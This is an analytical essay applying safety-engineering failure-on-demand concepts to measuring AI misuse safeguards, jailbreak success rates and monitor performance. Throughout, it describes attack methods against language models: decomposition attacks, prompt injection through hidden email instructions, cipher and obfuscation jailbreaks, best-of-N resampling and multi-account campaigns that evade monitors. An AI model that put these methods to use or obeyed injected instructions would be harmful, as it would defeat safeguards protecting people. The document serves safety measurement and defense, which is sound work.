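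The developer should choose the unit at which harm occurs, since matching alone doesn't settle which unit to use. A single fraudulent email can cheat its recipient, so each harmful answer may count as a separate demand. A weapon recipe that takes weeks of further questions and laboratory work to carry out causes harm only if the project succeeds, so the whole project may count as one demand.

Clymer and colleagues use the second kind of unit. They define a *misuse attempt* as a case in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They estimate annual risk by multiplying the expected number of attempts, the average probability that an attempt succeeds, and the expected damage from each success. This has the same form as the plant calculation with damage added, but the probability of success is not a PFD, because an attempt can fail in the laboratory after the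 safeguards have failed, or succeed without the assistant's help. They therefore subtract the risk that would exist if nobody had deployed the assistant.

### Hard cases

A user who gets a refusal may send the same prompt again. A model's answers vary, so a later try can succeed, and Yuan and colleagues therefore generated four answers to each test prompt and graded them separately. Each repeat is a new demand if demands are counted by message, but all the tries are one demand if they are counted by goal. If the first success comes on the twentieth try, the failure probability is 5% per message and 100% per goal. The tries may not be independent. A safeguard can easily recognise the repetition if it keeps a record of earlier messages, but identical text doesn't always mean the same goal, as Anthropic's 1,000 users show. Plant analysts also meet repeated events, and guidance from the US nuclear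 regulator, the NRC, has an entry on successive failures of the same component over a short interval.

Someone may instead split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines such a *decomposition attack* as a series of sub-requests that together accomplish a harmful intent, although none could do so alone. The harmful series in its data have between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven. Such a series contains no demand if each message is judged by its text alone, but one if demands are counted by goal. The data mark the sub-request at which the goal becomes achievable, which is a sensible place to put the demand. Similarly, when a tank slowly fills, the demand on its overflow protection occurs when the level passes the limit, not each time a litre is added. *Magnet* (2026), a paper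 on misuse spread over several sessions, supports a similar approach by recommending that defenders look at what a user has obtained over time, separately from what the user seems to intend.

Whether a safeguard could recognise the split project depends on how much of the history it reads. A classifier that reads one message at a time has almost no chance. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on transcripts of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. The monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at distinguishing harmful tasks that had been split up from harmless transcripts, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm at the right point.

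When the pieces of an attack are spread across different accounts, even a monitor that reads whole conversations can miss it. Brown and colleagues found that a standard monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks. Their own monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model for review. In simulated traffic it caught the attacks about 30% earlier, though its advantage narrowed as the volume of harmless traffic grew. The attack is one demand in either case, but only the second monitor has the information to detect it as one.

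A student and an attacker may ask a dual-use question in exactly the same words. If a demand is defined by intent, only the attacker's message is a demand, and no safeguard could tell the two messages apart from the text. If it is defined by effect, both messages are demands when the answer would materially help an attacker, and otherwise neither is. Blocking the student when the answer would materially help an attacker is a false refusal under the intent definition but correct operation under the effect definition. A developer who switches from intent to effect can therefore record fewer false refusals without helping any more students.

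*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a set of test prompts that keeps the underlying task roughly fixed while varying the intent from benign to dual-use to malicious. It can show whether a model adjusts its help to a prompt's apparent intent, but if an attacker copies the student's wording, the apparent intent is the same. To tell the two users apart, the developer needs information from outside the message. Clymer and colleagues mention the option of giving dangerous capabilities only to verified groups, such as university virologists. Alternatively, the model can give both users a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, as OpenAI's newer training encourages.

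An innocent request can also get a harmful answer. Anthropic distinguishes *instructed* outputs, which someone explicitly asked for, from *uninstructed* ones, which rest on Claude's own judgement, and generally holds uninstructed outputs to a higher standard. Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom and the model recommends a mixture that gives off poisonous gas. The answer is a demand on the output classifier, which could detect the harm. The request is not a demand on the input classifier, whether judged by text or by intent, because there was nothing for that classifier to detect. The equivalent in the plant is an overpressure caused by its own controller.

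In a *prompt injection*, the harmful instruction comes from a third party. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise some emails, and one contains a hidden instruction to do something else. The user's message is harmless by any criterion, but the hidden instruction counts as one demand. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors judging the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on these attacks, little better than chance, while those judging the agent's actions scored 0.99. A safeguard that checks only what the user asked for will therefore miss a demand that it could detect by checking what the agent is about to do.

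Agents also make it harder to say when a demand begins and ends, since a single message, usually with a single goal, can lead to hundreds of actions. Counting each action as a demand would make the failure probability look very small, for the same reason that counting messages does. Pramod and colleagues treat the harm as a stretch of the transcript, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one of their transcripts, where the user sends the task in pieces, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that stepped in at message 60 would have stopped the last email but not the theft of the passwords. One demand therefore gives the safeguard several chances to act, and the later ones prevent less of the harm. The median stretch was ten messages long in the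 decomposition attacks and only two in the prompt injections, where the safeguard has to react almost at once.

If an automated attack sent 200,000 queries for one goal and succeeded once, the failure probability would be 0.0005% per message, which is below the SIL 4 band, but 100% per goal. However, the volume alone should make such an attack easy to notice.

### The case for counting messages

Counting each message as one demand has practical advantages. The input classifier in Clymer and colleagues' scheme acts on and logs each message separately, so a developer can count its decisions without guessing which messages belong together. Engineers define a demand by something the safety function can sense, so it would be unfair to count a missed campaign spread over five accounts as the failure of a classifier that has access to only one message. Messages are also plentiful, whereas a developer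 might identify only a few campaigns a year, too few for a useful estimate of the failure probability.

People who measure harm by completed projects reply that a low failure rate per message may mean very little. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies distinguishes a single toxic reply from the harmful processes his team tests for, which take many interactions with a model. A universal jailbreak matters because it can let a user get accurate help throughout such a process. Clymer and colleagues likewise allow their red team to reword a request, break it into parts and combine pieces of several answers, because the test is whether the team gets the information.

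The failure rate per message can also move in the wrong direction. If the actor in the example had sent another 1,000 useless messages, the rate would have halved to 0.2% while the harm stayed the same. If the developer instead banned accounts sooner, the actor might give up after 100 messages, having received one harmful answer and met one goal. The rate would then rise from 0.4% to 1%, moving from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1, although the actor had met one goal instead of three. A developer who used that rate as a target would therefore have a reason to avoid banning accounts.

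The reply is persuasive for harms that take many interactions. Messages are still the natural thing to log, and the failure rate per message can help an engineer find the weak layer, but a rating of the whole set of safeguards should use goals or campaigns. The reply is weaker for harms that a single answer can cause. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a small number of requests can cause significant harm, partly because the developer may not have time to respond. For those harms, the message, the goal and the campaign may be the same event, and whether the safeguard stops the first attempt matters much more than the choice of unit.

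## Reading a jailbreak success rate as a probability of failure on demand

A jailbreak test produces a fraction, such as 44 successes in 1,000 attacks. A PFD is also a fraction, so a developer could look up 0.044 in the low-demand column and read off SIL 1. But engineers use "PFD" for fractions of two different things, and whether the lookup makes sense depends on which one is meant.

### A share of time or a share of demands

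For hardware such as the shut-off valve, PFD is the share of time spent in a failed state. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) applies this definition to the protection system of a nuclear power station, dividing the time the system is unavailable by its total mission time. Its simulation of 10,000 ten-year histories gives two versions of the figure. The real PFD counts unavailable time from the moment of failure, while the visible PFD counts it only from the moment someone detects the failure. The difference between them is the time when the system has failed but operators still rely on it.

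The share of time a device spends failed equals the chance that it is failed during a demand only if demands arrive independently of failures. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) puts the usual rate of demands between one in 10 years and one in 10,000 years, rare enough that their effect on the device can be ignored.

Software faults, unlike a rusted valve, cause failures only on some inputs. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) therefore treats each input as a demand with its own probability of failure. It combines these probabilities with an *operational profile*, the software engineer's name for a demand profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input. If P(x) is the probability that the next demand is of kind x, and f(x) is the probability that the program fails on that kind, then

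PFD = Σ P(x) · f(x),

where the sum runs over all kinds of demand. A program has no PFD until someone specifies the profile.

In an invented example, a chatbot receives three kinds of harmful request. The probability that its safeguards fail on each kind stays the same, but the mix of requests changes.

| Kind of harmful request | Safeguards fail | Share in an ordinary month | Share after skilled attackers arrive |
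|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |
| Copied jailbreak | 2% | 9.9% | 30% |
| Custom-built attack | 40% | 0.1% | 10% |
| All requests (PFD) | | 0.33% | 4.7% |

The PFD rises fourteenfold and moves from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1, although the safeguards have not changed. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same general point, that identical software can be much more or less reliable under different patterns of use. It adds that engineers can study reliability in benign surroundings, whereas security requires analysing a malicious actor. With misuse safeguards, the malicious actor also helps determine the pattern of use.

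IEC 61508 calculates PFD only for random hardware failures, and not from a demand profile. It addresses systematic failures, including all software faults, by prescribing methods of development and checking. Safety standards generally require more of this work where a failure would be more serious. The aviation standard DO-178C, for example, sets 71 assurance objectives for the most critical software (Littlewood and Strigini, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, 2014). Specialists in software reliability reply that even a fault that never changes causes failures at unpredictable times, because nobody knows which demand will come next. Since the demands are random, a failure probability makes sense even for a program that never wears out.

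Littlewood and Strigini also connect the prescribed methods to a probability. Following a strict standard may give a developer some confidence, c, that the program has no faults. The chance of no failures in n independent demands is c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the PFD if there are faults. For a chatbot, c is practically zero, since testers keep finding jailbreaks. If p is 0.001, the chance of no failures is therefore 37% after 1,000 demands and keeps falling with further demands.

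*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the profile-based reading directly to IEC 61508, treating each statistical experiment as one demand on a safety function. The tester draws demands from the profile, keeps the system's configuration fixed and resets the system between demands. An *oracle*, a dependable way of recognising failures, classifies each outcome. Under those assumptions, the outcomes are independent trials and the proportion of failures estimates the PFD. Jailbreak tests rarely meet all these conditions, because their prompts seldom come from real traffic, an attacker learns from each refusal, and the oracle is usually another language model.

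### What a jailbreak test estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They begin with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients, with the trial's figures as evidence. If the trial had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, the figures would not support that claim, however many patients took part.

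They apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks by defining the probability that a test is supposed to estimate. Their definition has three parts:

- a *success criterion*, which specifies the responses that count as undesirable
- a *goal distribution*, which gives the probability of each harmful thing an attacker might want
- the *conditions*, such as the attacker's resources and information and the constraints on the attack

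Once a tester has fixed these and a rule for combining several attempts at one goal, the *attack success probability*, α, is well defined. The attack success rate (ASR) estimates α. In a test, a list of prompts stands in for the goal distribution, and a human or automated *judge* stands in for the success criterion.

This framework contains nearly everything a PFD requires. The success criterion defines a dangerous failure, the goal distribution and conditions make up the demand profile, and the rule for combining attempts sets the unit of demand. Chouldechova and colleagues come especially close to software reliability when they discuss comparing risk areas. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the researchers wrote easier prompts for adult content. If both sets of prompts came from harmful prompts that people had sent to a deployed system, the difference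 would reflect how the system behaves in use.

Published lists can be far from that ideal. A widely cited evaluation by Chu and colleagues used 160 "harmful" prompts that were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the prompts were harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They compared ten prompts about political activities with OpenAI's policy and judged that one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Calculating a PFD from such a list would count ordinary questions as demands and correct answers as dangerous failures.

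### One answer or the best of 392

The combining rule can change a result more than the attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison that Huang and colleagues made on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model Meta released in 2023. One of the methods compared, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, appends a string of characters to the prompt and improves the string over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues took one answer per goal from this method and reported a success rate of 0.31. For their own method, they left the prompt unchanged, generated eight answers under each of 49 sampling settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful of the 392. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for this method.

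If one answer succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 0.01 and k at 392, this comes to 0.98. A safeguard that fails on one answer in a hundred fails on nearly every goal if the attacker can ask 392 times. Both published rates could serve as PFDs, but for different demands. The 0.31 applies to one answer after the prompt has been optimised at length, and the 0.89 applies to a goal pursued through 392 answers by someone who can recognise the useful one.

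Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers under every setting to find out how much of the 0.89 came from the sampling settings. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). The best-of-49 rate still rose with temperature, because more goals went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Since the chance of success differs between goals, a developer can't calculate the failure probability per goal by putting the average p into the formula.

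Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than plain repetition. Chu and colleagues had reported best-of-about-50 success rates for 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, with a top score of 0.88 and most methods below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the original prompts 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0 and reached 0.83. They used a different judge, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, and a model from 2023 is no guide to the safeguards of 2026. With any model, though, a tester could credit a jailbreak with success that repetition alone would have produced. To interpret a high best-of-50 rate, the tester needs to know what 50 plain requests would have achieved.

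### When the judge is wrong

Automated judges make two kinds of mistake. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly marks as harmful, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. For a test with one answer per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate as

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

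Moderate judge errors distort the measured ASR only moderately when safeguards are weak, but severely when α is as small as a good PFD should be. Suppose safeguards fail on one demand in a thousand (α = 0.001), and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The expected ASR is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.0109, about eleven times the true rate. This would place the safeguards in the SIL 1 band instead of SIL 2.

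In a test of 100,000 answers, this judge would mark 1,089 as harmful, but only 90 of those would actually be harmful. If the developer then halved the true failure probability, the measured rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.04%, so the test could hardly detect the improvement. Even with perfect safeguards, the measured rate would be 1%.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α:

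α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

But the correction requires a very precise FPR. If the developer believed the rate was 1.1% when it was 1%, the estimate of α in this example would be below zero. It is more practical to have people read all 1,089 marked answers and discard the false alarms. This would still leave out the 10 harmful answers that the judge missed, but counting 90 instead of 100 is a much smaller error than counting 1,089.

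Judge errors also differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same α of 0.5 and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's answers, but their expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. They also cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. Under a rule-based judge, a jailbreak succeeded on 24% of goals with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

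### Anthropic's classifiers

Some of the best-known figures on jailbreak safeguards come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested input and output classifiers trained on synthetic examples. Anthropic generated the examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which allows a recipe for mustard, for instance, but not one for mustard gas. The company then tried 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86% succeeded without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them.

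As a PFD per prompt, 0.044 is nominally in the SIL 1 band. The 86% is the failure probability of refusal training alone on the same prompts. If every prompt that beat the full system would also have beaten the model alone, the classifiers failed on 4.4 of every 86 prompts that got past the model's refusals, or about 5%. Anthropic deliberately made the profile hard by including many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get around classifiers. But the classifiers' training data contained text in the style of known jailbreaks, so an attacker with a new idea might succeed more than 4.4% of the time.

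Anthropic also let the public attack the system for a week in February 2025. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and four participants succeeded, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company reports 339 participants and over 300,000 chats, but it counted only people who had passed at least one question. Four successes among 339 participants give a failure probability of 1.2% per participant, in the SIL 1 band. Counting all 13,960 people who tried the demonstration lowers the figure to 0.03%, in the SIL 3 band, but this larger group presumably includes many who typed a few messages out of curiosity. Neither figure describes a serious attacker outside the demonstration, who would have no automatic grader to confirm correct answers but might have more than a week.

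The second generation corrected weaknesses that further testing had exposed. In a *reconstruction attack*, someone scatters the pieces of a harmful question through harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble it. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the model answers in code, for example by calling chemical reagents food flavourings, so a classifier that reads only the answer finds nothing wrong. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with ones that read each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A *linear probe*, which needs little compute and detects harmful content from the model's internal activity, monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

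Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and sent about 198,000 queries. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", or 0.005 per thousand queries. As a probability, that is 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the lower limit of the SIL 4 band. Compared with the 2025 figure of 4.4%, it seems to be a nearly 9,000-fold improvement.

The two figures can't be compared because the new one measures how often red-teamers discovered an attack method, while the old one measures how often a prompt worked. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. An attack that answered only five would not count, even though it had obtained five harmful answers. The new figure's denominator also includes every query that red-teamers sent while searching,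 so useless queries lower the rate. Someone who already had the successful attack could use it to get at least six of the eight questions answered, so for that person the failure probability is at least 75%.

The discovery rate is more useful for comparing systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested in similar ways. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to their implementation of the older design, or 0.019 per thousand, nearly four times the newer system's rate. Even this comparison is rough, because they changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between campaigns, and the newer system's rate is based on a single discovery.

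Cunningham and colleagues also report a result closer in form to the 4.4%. They ran linear probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teamers, and the best version had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. This is a rate per exchange on a fixed set of attacks, so it can be read as a PFD, again in the SIL 1 band. But they used different attacks from the 2025 test and tested the probe alone, so the difference between 4.4% and 1.4% doesn't measure progress between the two complete systems.

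The success criterion matters as much as the denominator, because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions with two obfuscation attacks, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. A judge that only checks whether the model complied would count answers obtained with either attack as full failures of the safeguards. Requiring half the detail of an answer from the unprotected model is a stricter test of harm, but the number of failures then depends on where the developer sets the threshold.

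The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in which Anthropic ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The system flagged about one query in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the false-refusal rate is at most 0.05% of traffic. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful queries the system failed to flag.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding infrastructure could act as effective jailbreaks, so chatbot safeguards also have a PFD in the hardware sense. In the earlier example of a classifier that is disconnected for a fraction 0.000057 of the time, outages would add about 0.00005 to the PFD if 86% of attacks succeeded during them. That is negligible compared with the classifier's own failure probability of 0.044. If a developer reduced that probability to 10⁻⁵, most failures would come from outages, and hourly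 connection checks would no longer be frequent enough.

### One attack with many settings

Naming an attack doesn't fully specify the profile, because most attacks have adjustable settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested *bijection learning*, in which the attacker teaches a model a substitution cipher through examples and then asks the harmful question in that cipher. They made 36 versions by varying the number of letters the cipher changes and the number of examples, and tried each version on the same 100 goals with three small open models.

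| Model | Mean of 36 versions | Best version | At least one version succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Researchers usually publish the best version's success rate. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two additional measures. *Union coverage*, shown in the last column, is the share of goals for which at least one version succeeds. The *variant sensitivity measure* is the gap between the best and mean rates, divided by the best rate. It is 0.80 for Mistral-7B, whose best rate is five times the mean.

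Each of the three columns can be read as the PFD for a different attacker. The mean applies to someone who picks a version at random, the best rate to someone who already knows which version works best, and union coverage to someone who tries all 36 versions on each goal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean falls in the SIL 1 band, while the other two rates are too high for any SIL. The mean also depends on which versions the testers included, since a few ineffective ones would lower it. Real attackers share what works, so they are unlikely to choose at random for long.

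The most successful version of the cipher on Mistral-7B also shows why a baseline is necessary. As the paper defines this setting, it leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the cipher did not disguise the requests. Much of the 81% may reflect how readily this model answers undisguised requests.

Other attacks vary less between settings. PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to persuade another, succeeded on 69% of goals with its best version against Mistral-7B and averaged 40%. After three rounds, at least one of three persuasion styles had succeeded on 88% of goals. Each style worked on some goals where the others failed, which a single success rate would not show.

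### The MLCommons benchmark

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried to standardise the whole process, from choosing prompts to grading responses. They built the benchmark for MLCommons, an engineering consortium, and tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts in 11 hazard categories. They sent the prompts first as written and then disguised by 11 known jailbreak attacks, with one message per conversation. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the *resilience gap*.

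The paired design supplies a baseline, which many jailbreak studies lack. For violent crimes, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% without attacks to 16.67% with them, so most of the failures under attack came from the attacks. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Three of the larger models also gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have detected the jailbreaks, failed to interpret the disguised requests, or produced answers that the judge couldn't decode. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

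Neither overall rate is a PFD for ordinary use, because the testers selected both the goals and the attacks. They kept prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models, favoured those that most of the 12 had handled safely, and chose the final 24 in each category by hand. They also picked the settings that made each attack most successful on three development models. These choices are sensible for finding differences between systems, but they make the profile artificial. The average also combines attacks with very different success rates. Role-play and template jailbreaks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks, direct overrides and small text perturbations did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time.

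The judge's errors make the absolute rates even harder to use. On responses that people had labelled, it marked 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. If those error rates applied to the benchmark, the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues would predict an ASR of at least 37.9%, even for perfectly safe models. The observed ASR was only 18.65%, which gives an impossible probability of α = −0.42. The judge's error rates on the benchmark must therefore have been different, probably because the labelled set, which came from only 15 prompts, contained a larger share of responses that were hard to judge.

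Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They rely on relative grades, which compare each model with a reference model under the same judge. Errors that affect all models equally can cancel out in that comparison, but they remain in a PFD, which is an absolute number. They also affect the benchmark's top grade, which requires an unsafe rate of no more than 0.1%. If the judge wrongly marked even 1% of safe responses as unsafe, a perfect system would miss that grade.

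### Quoting a success rate with its profile

An attack success rate can reasonably serve as a PFD if the developer states the profile along with the number and the judge's false-positive rate is small compared with the PFD. The profile includes where the goals came from, which attacks the testers used, how many attempts they allowed, which version of the system they attacked and what counted as harmful help. Anthropic's 4.4% meets most of these conditions. For a prompt drawn from the company's synthetic set of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its classifiers gave harmful help with a probability of about 0.044, as the grader judged it.

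The developer can't reliably estimate a month's failures by multiplying 0.044 by the number of harmful requests. The result will be too high if most people who want harmful help ask plainly and the model refuses nearly all of them, or too low if many of them copy a jailbreak that the synthetic set lacked. A PFD for the deployed service would require a sample of the harmful requests people actually send, including those that neither the model nor the classifiers recognised.

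Without such a sample, a developer can still set an upper limit on the PFD for the tested attacks. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so for the same goals and one attempt each, no mixture of these attacks can have a higher PFD than the most successful one. In the MLCommons results, the limit over attack categories would be 35.7%, averaged over the eight models and before any allowance for judge error. Quoting the success rate of the most successful attack is cautious and doesn't require knowing how often people use it.

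The ceiling covers only attacks that someone has tried. Participants in a bounty programme tested an intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers with 569,000 red-team queries, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to all the target questions in nearly full detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the same system.

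## Dependence between attempts and between safeguards

Most attackers try more than once, and chatbots usually have more than one safeguard. The simplest way to account for both is to multiply probabilities. For repeated attempts, this gives the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For two layers that each miss 5% of attacks, it implies that both miss 0.25% of them. These calculations assume independence, which means that the outcome of one attempt or layer doesn't change the odds for another. Harmful requests often violate that assumption, partly because some goals are much easier to achieve than others.

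### Goals of unequal difficulty

Suppose a test finds that 1% of single tries succeed, averaged over many goals. If every goal is equally hard, an attacker who makes 100 tries at a goal has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the average would also be 1% if tries never succeeded on 90% of the goals and succeeded one time in ten on the rest. Then 100 tries per goal would succeed on only about 10% of goals, and further tries would add almost nothing. A test with one try per goal can't distinguish the two cases.

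For a given average success rate, independent tries succeed on the most goals when all goals are equally hard. A developer who puts the average into the formula will therefore overestimate how many goals attackers reach by persisting. But if the dangerous goals are among those attackers can achieve, someone who wants one of them is almost certain to succeed within 100 tries.

Real goals probably don't divide so neatly. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If θ is the probability that one try at a goal succeeds, the density of goals at θ is proportional to

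θ^(a−1) · (1 − θ)^(b−1),

and the average of θ is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, many goals crowd towards zero.

This shape determines what persistence achieves. A goal withstands N independent tries with probability (1 − θ)^N, which is close to e^(−θN) when θ is small. After N tries, most goals with θ well above 1/N have fallen and most with θ well below 1/N have not, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of goals with θ below 1/N. Near zero the density behaves like θ^(a−1), and the area under that curve up to 1/N is proportional to N^(−a). Feng and colleagues prove the exact version for large N:

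unbroken share ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

The next table compares three invented sets of goals with the same average of 1% per try. It gives the share of goals achieved.

| Tries per goal | Every goal at 1% | One goal in ten at 10%, the rest never | Beta distribution, a = 0.5 and b = 49.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
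| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 78% |

Under the Beta distribution, going from 1,000 tries to 10,000 cuts the unbroken share from 22% to 7%, a factor of roughly the square root of ten. All three columns are compatible with a PFD of 1% per try.

### Findings from repeated sampling

Feng and colleagues used the power law to forecast the success rate after 1,000 tries from only 100 tries per goal. To estimate the share of goals still unbroken after N tries, their preferred method multiplies the share unbroken after n tries by (n/N)^a. If half the goals are unbroken after 100 tries and a is 0.4, about 20% should remain unbroken after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract and 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that did worse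 on the first try had overtaken its rival by the fifteenth, so a ranking by single tries can be wrong for a persistent attacker. They warn that a and b describe one set of goals under one attack and one judge, and that a different set may need a new fit.

Other researchers have found that the Beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) had to add a separate group of goals with no chance of success, because so many goals failed on all 100 tries. If such a group exists, the overall success rate levels off below 100%, no matter how many tries the attacker makes. But 100 failures in a row are weak evidence that a goal has no chance of success. A goal with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per try would fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time.

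In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. In his model the success probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Fewer goals have a success probability very close to zero than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent rises slowly with the number of tries instead of staying at a. He fitted this distribution to results from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 100 variations of each prompt, and extrapolated to 10,000 variations. If he is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will predict too few successes at very large numbers of tries, while one that ignores unbreakable goals will predict too many.

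Unequal difficulty also affects the chance of success from one try to the next. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, tested 60 prompts on three small open models, sending each prompt unchanged up to ten times. Phi-3 Mini withstood five tries on 57% of the prompts. If the chance of success per try were constant, it would have withstood ten tries on 32% (0.57²), but it did so on 48%. Topol suggests that the guardrails weaken during the early tries. A simpler explanation is that the easy prompts succeed early and leave the hard ones. Topol describes the chance per try as largely constant for the other two models, but they failed on only six and four of the 60 prompts, too few to establish a pattern.

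### Attempts that inform later attempts

These models assume that each attempt at a goal is independent and has the same probability of success. Biroli says his model does not describe attacks in which one attempt guides the next, as when someone rewords a refused request.

Learning a little from each failure can help an attacker more than making many extra attempts. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the chance by one percentage point, so the tenth attempt has a 10% chance. The attacker then has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 9.6% if the chance stayed at 1%. Extrapolating from the average success rate of first attempts would therefore underestimate the chance of success over repeated attempts, whereas unequal difficulty leads to an overestimate.

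The number of tries is also a poor guide to an attack's strength. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested two automated attacks against a guard model, which classifies prompts and answers. One attack evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per goal and got past the guard on 3% of attempts. The other used a language model that read the target's replies and revised its prompts. It evaluated only 24 candidates per goal and got past the guard on 19% of attempts. Both attacks used feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning, but it does show that the success rate can't be calculated from the number of tries alone.

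Defenders can also learn from attempts. Clymer and colleagues describe bans and daily retraining. A ban may stop an account before its fiftieth attempt, and retraining may make that attempt less likely to succeed than the first.

Attackers also learn from each other. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and fails on 1% of them over the long run. If the failures are independent, it gives harmful help about ten times a day. Suppose instead that it fails only on one day in a hundred, when a universal jailbreak circulates and every harmful request succeeds. The PFD is still 1%, with an average of ten failures a day, but the failures arrive 1,000 at a time. If those days fall at random, a developer who monitors the service for a week has a 93% chance of finding no failures. A team able to investigate 20 incidents a day could deal with the independent failures but not with 1,000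 at once.

Someone who publishes a jailbreak makes every later demand of that kind more dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness, and someone whose request is refused can rephrase it in a way the safeguard may miss. Plants have few equivalents. A power cut may cause several demands at once, and a manufacturer may sell the same defective valve to a hundred sites. But a blocked outlet at one site doesn't make the next overpressure more likely to expose the defect, and stopping one overpressure doesn't lead to another that the valve can't stop.

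### How engineers combine layers

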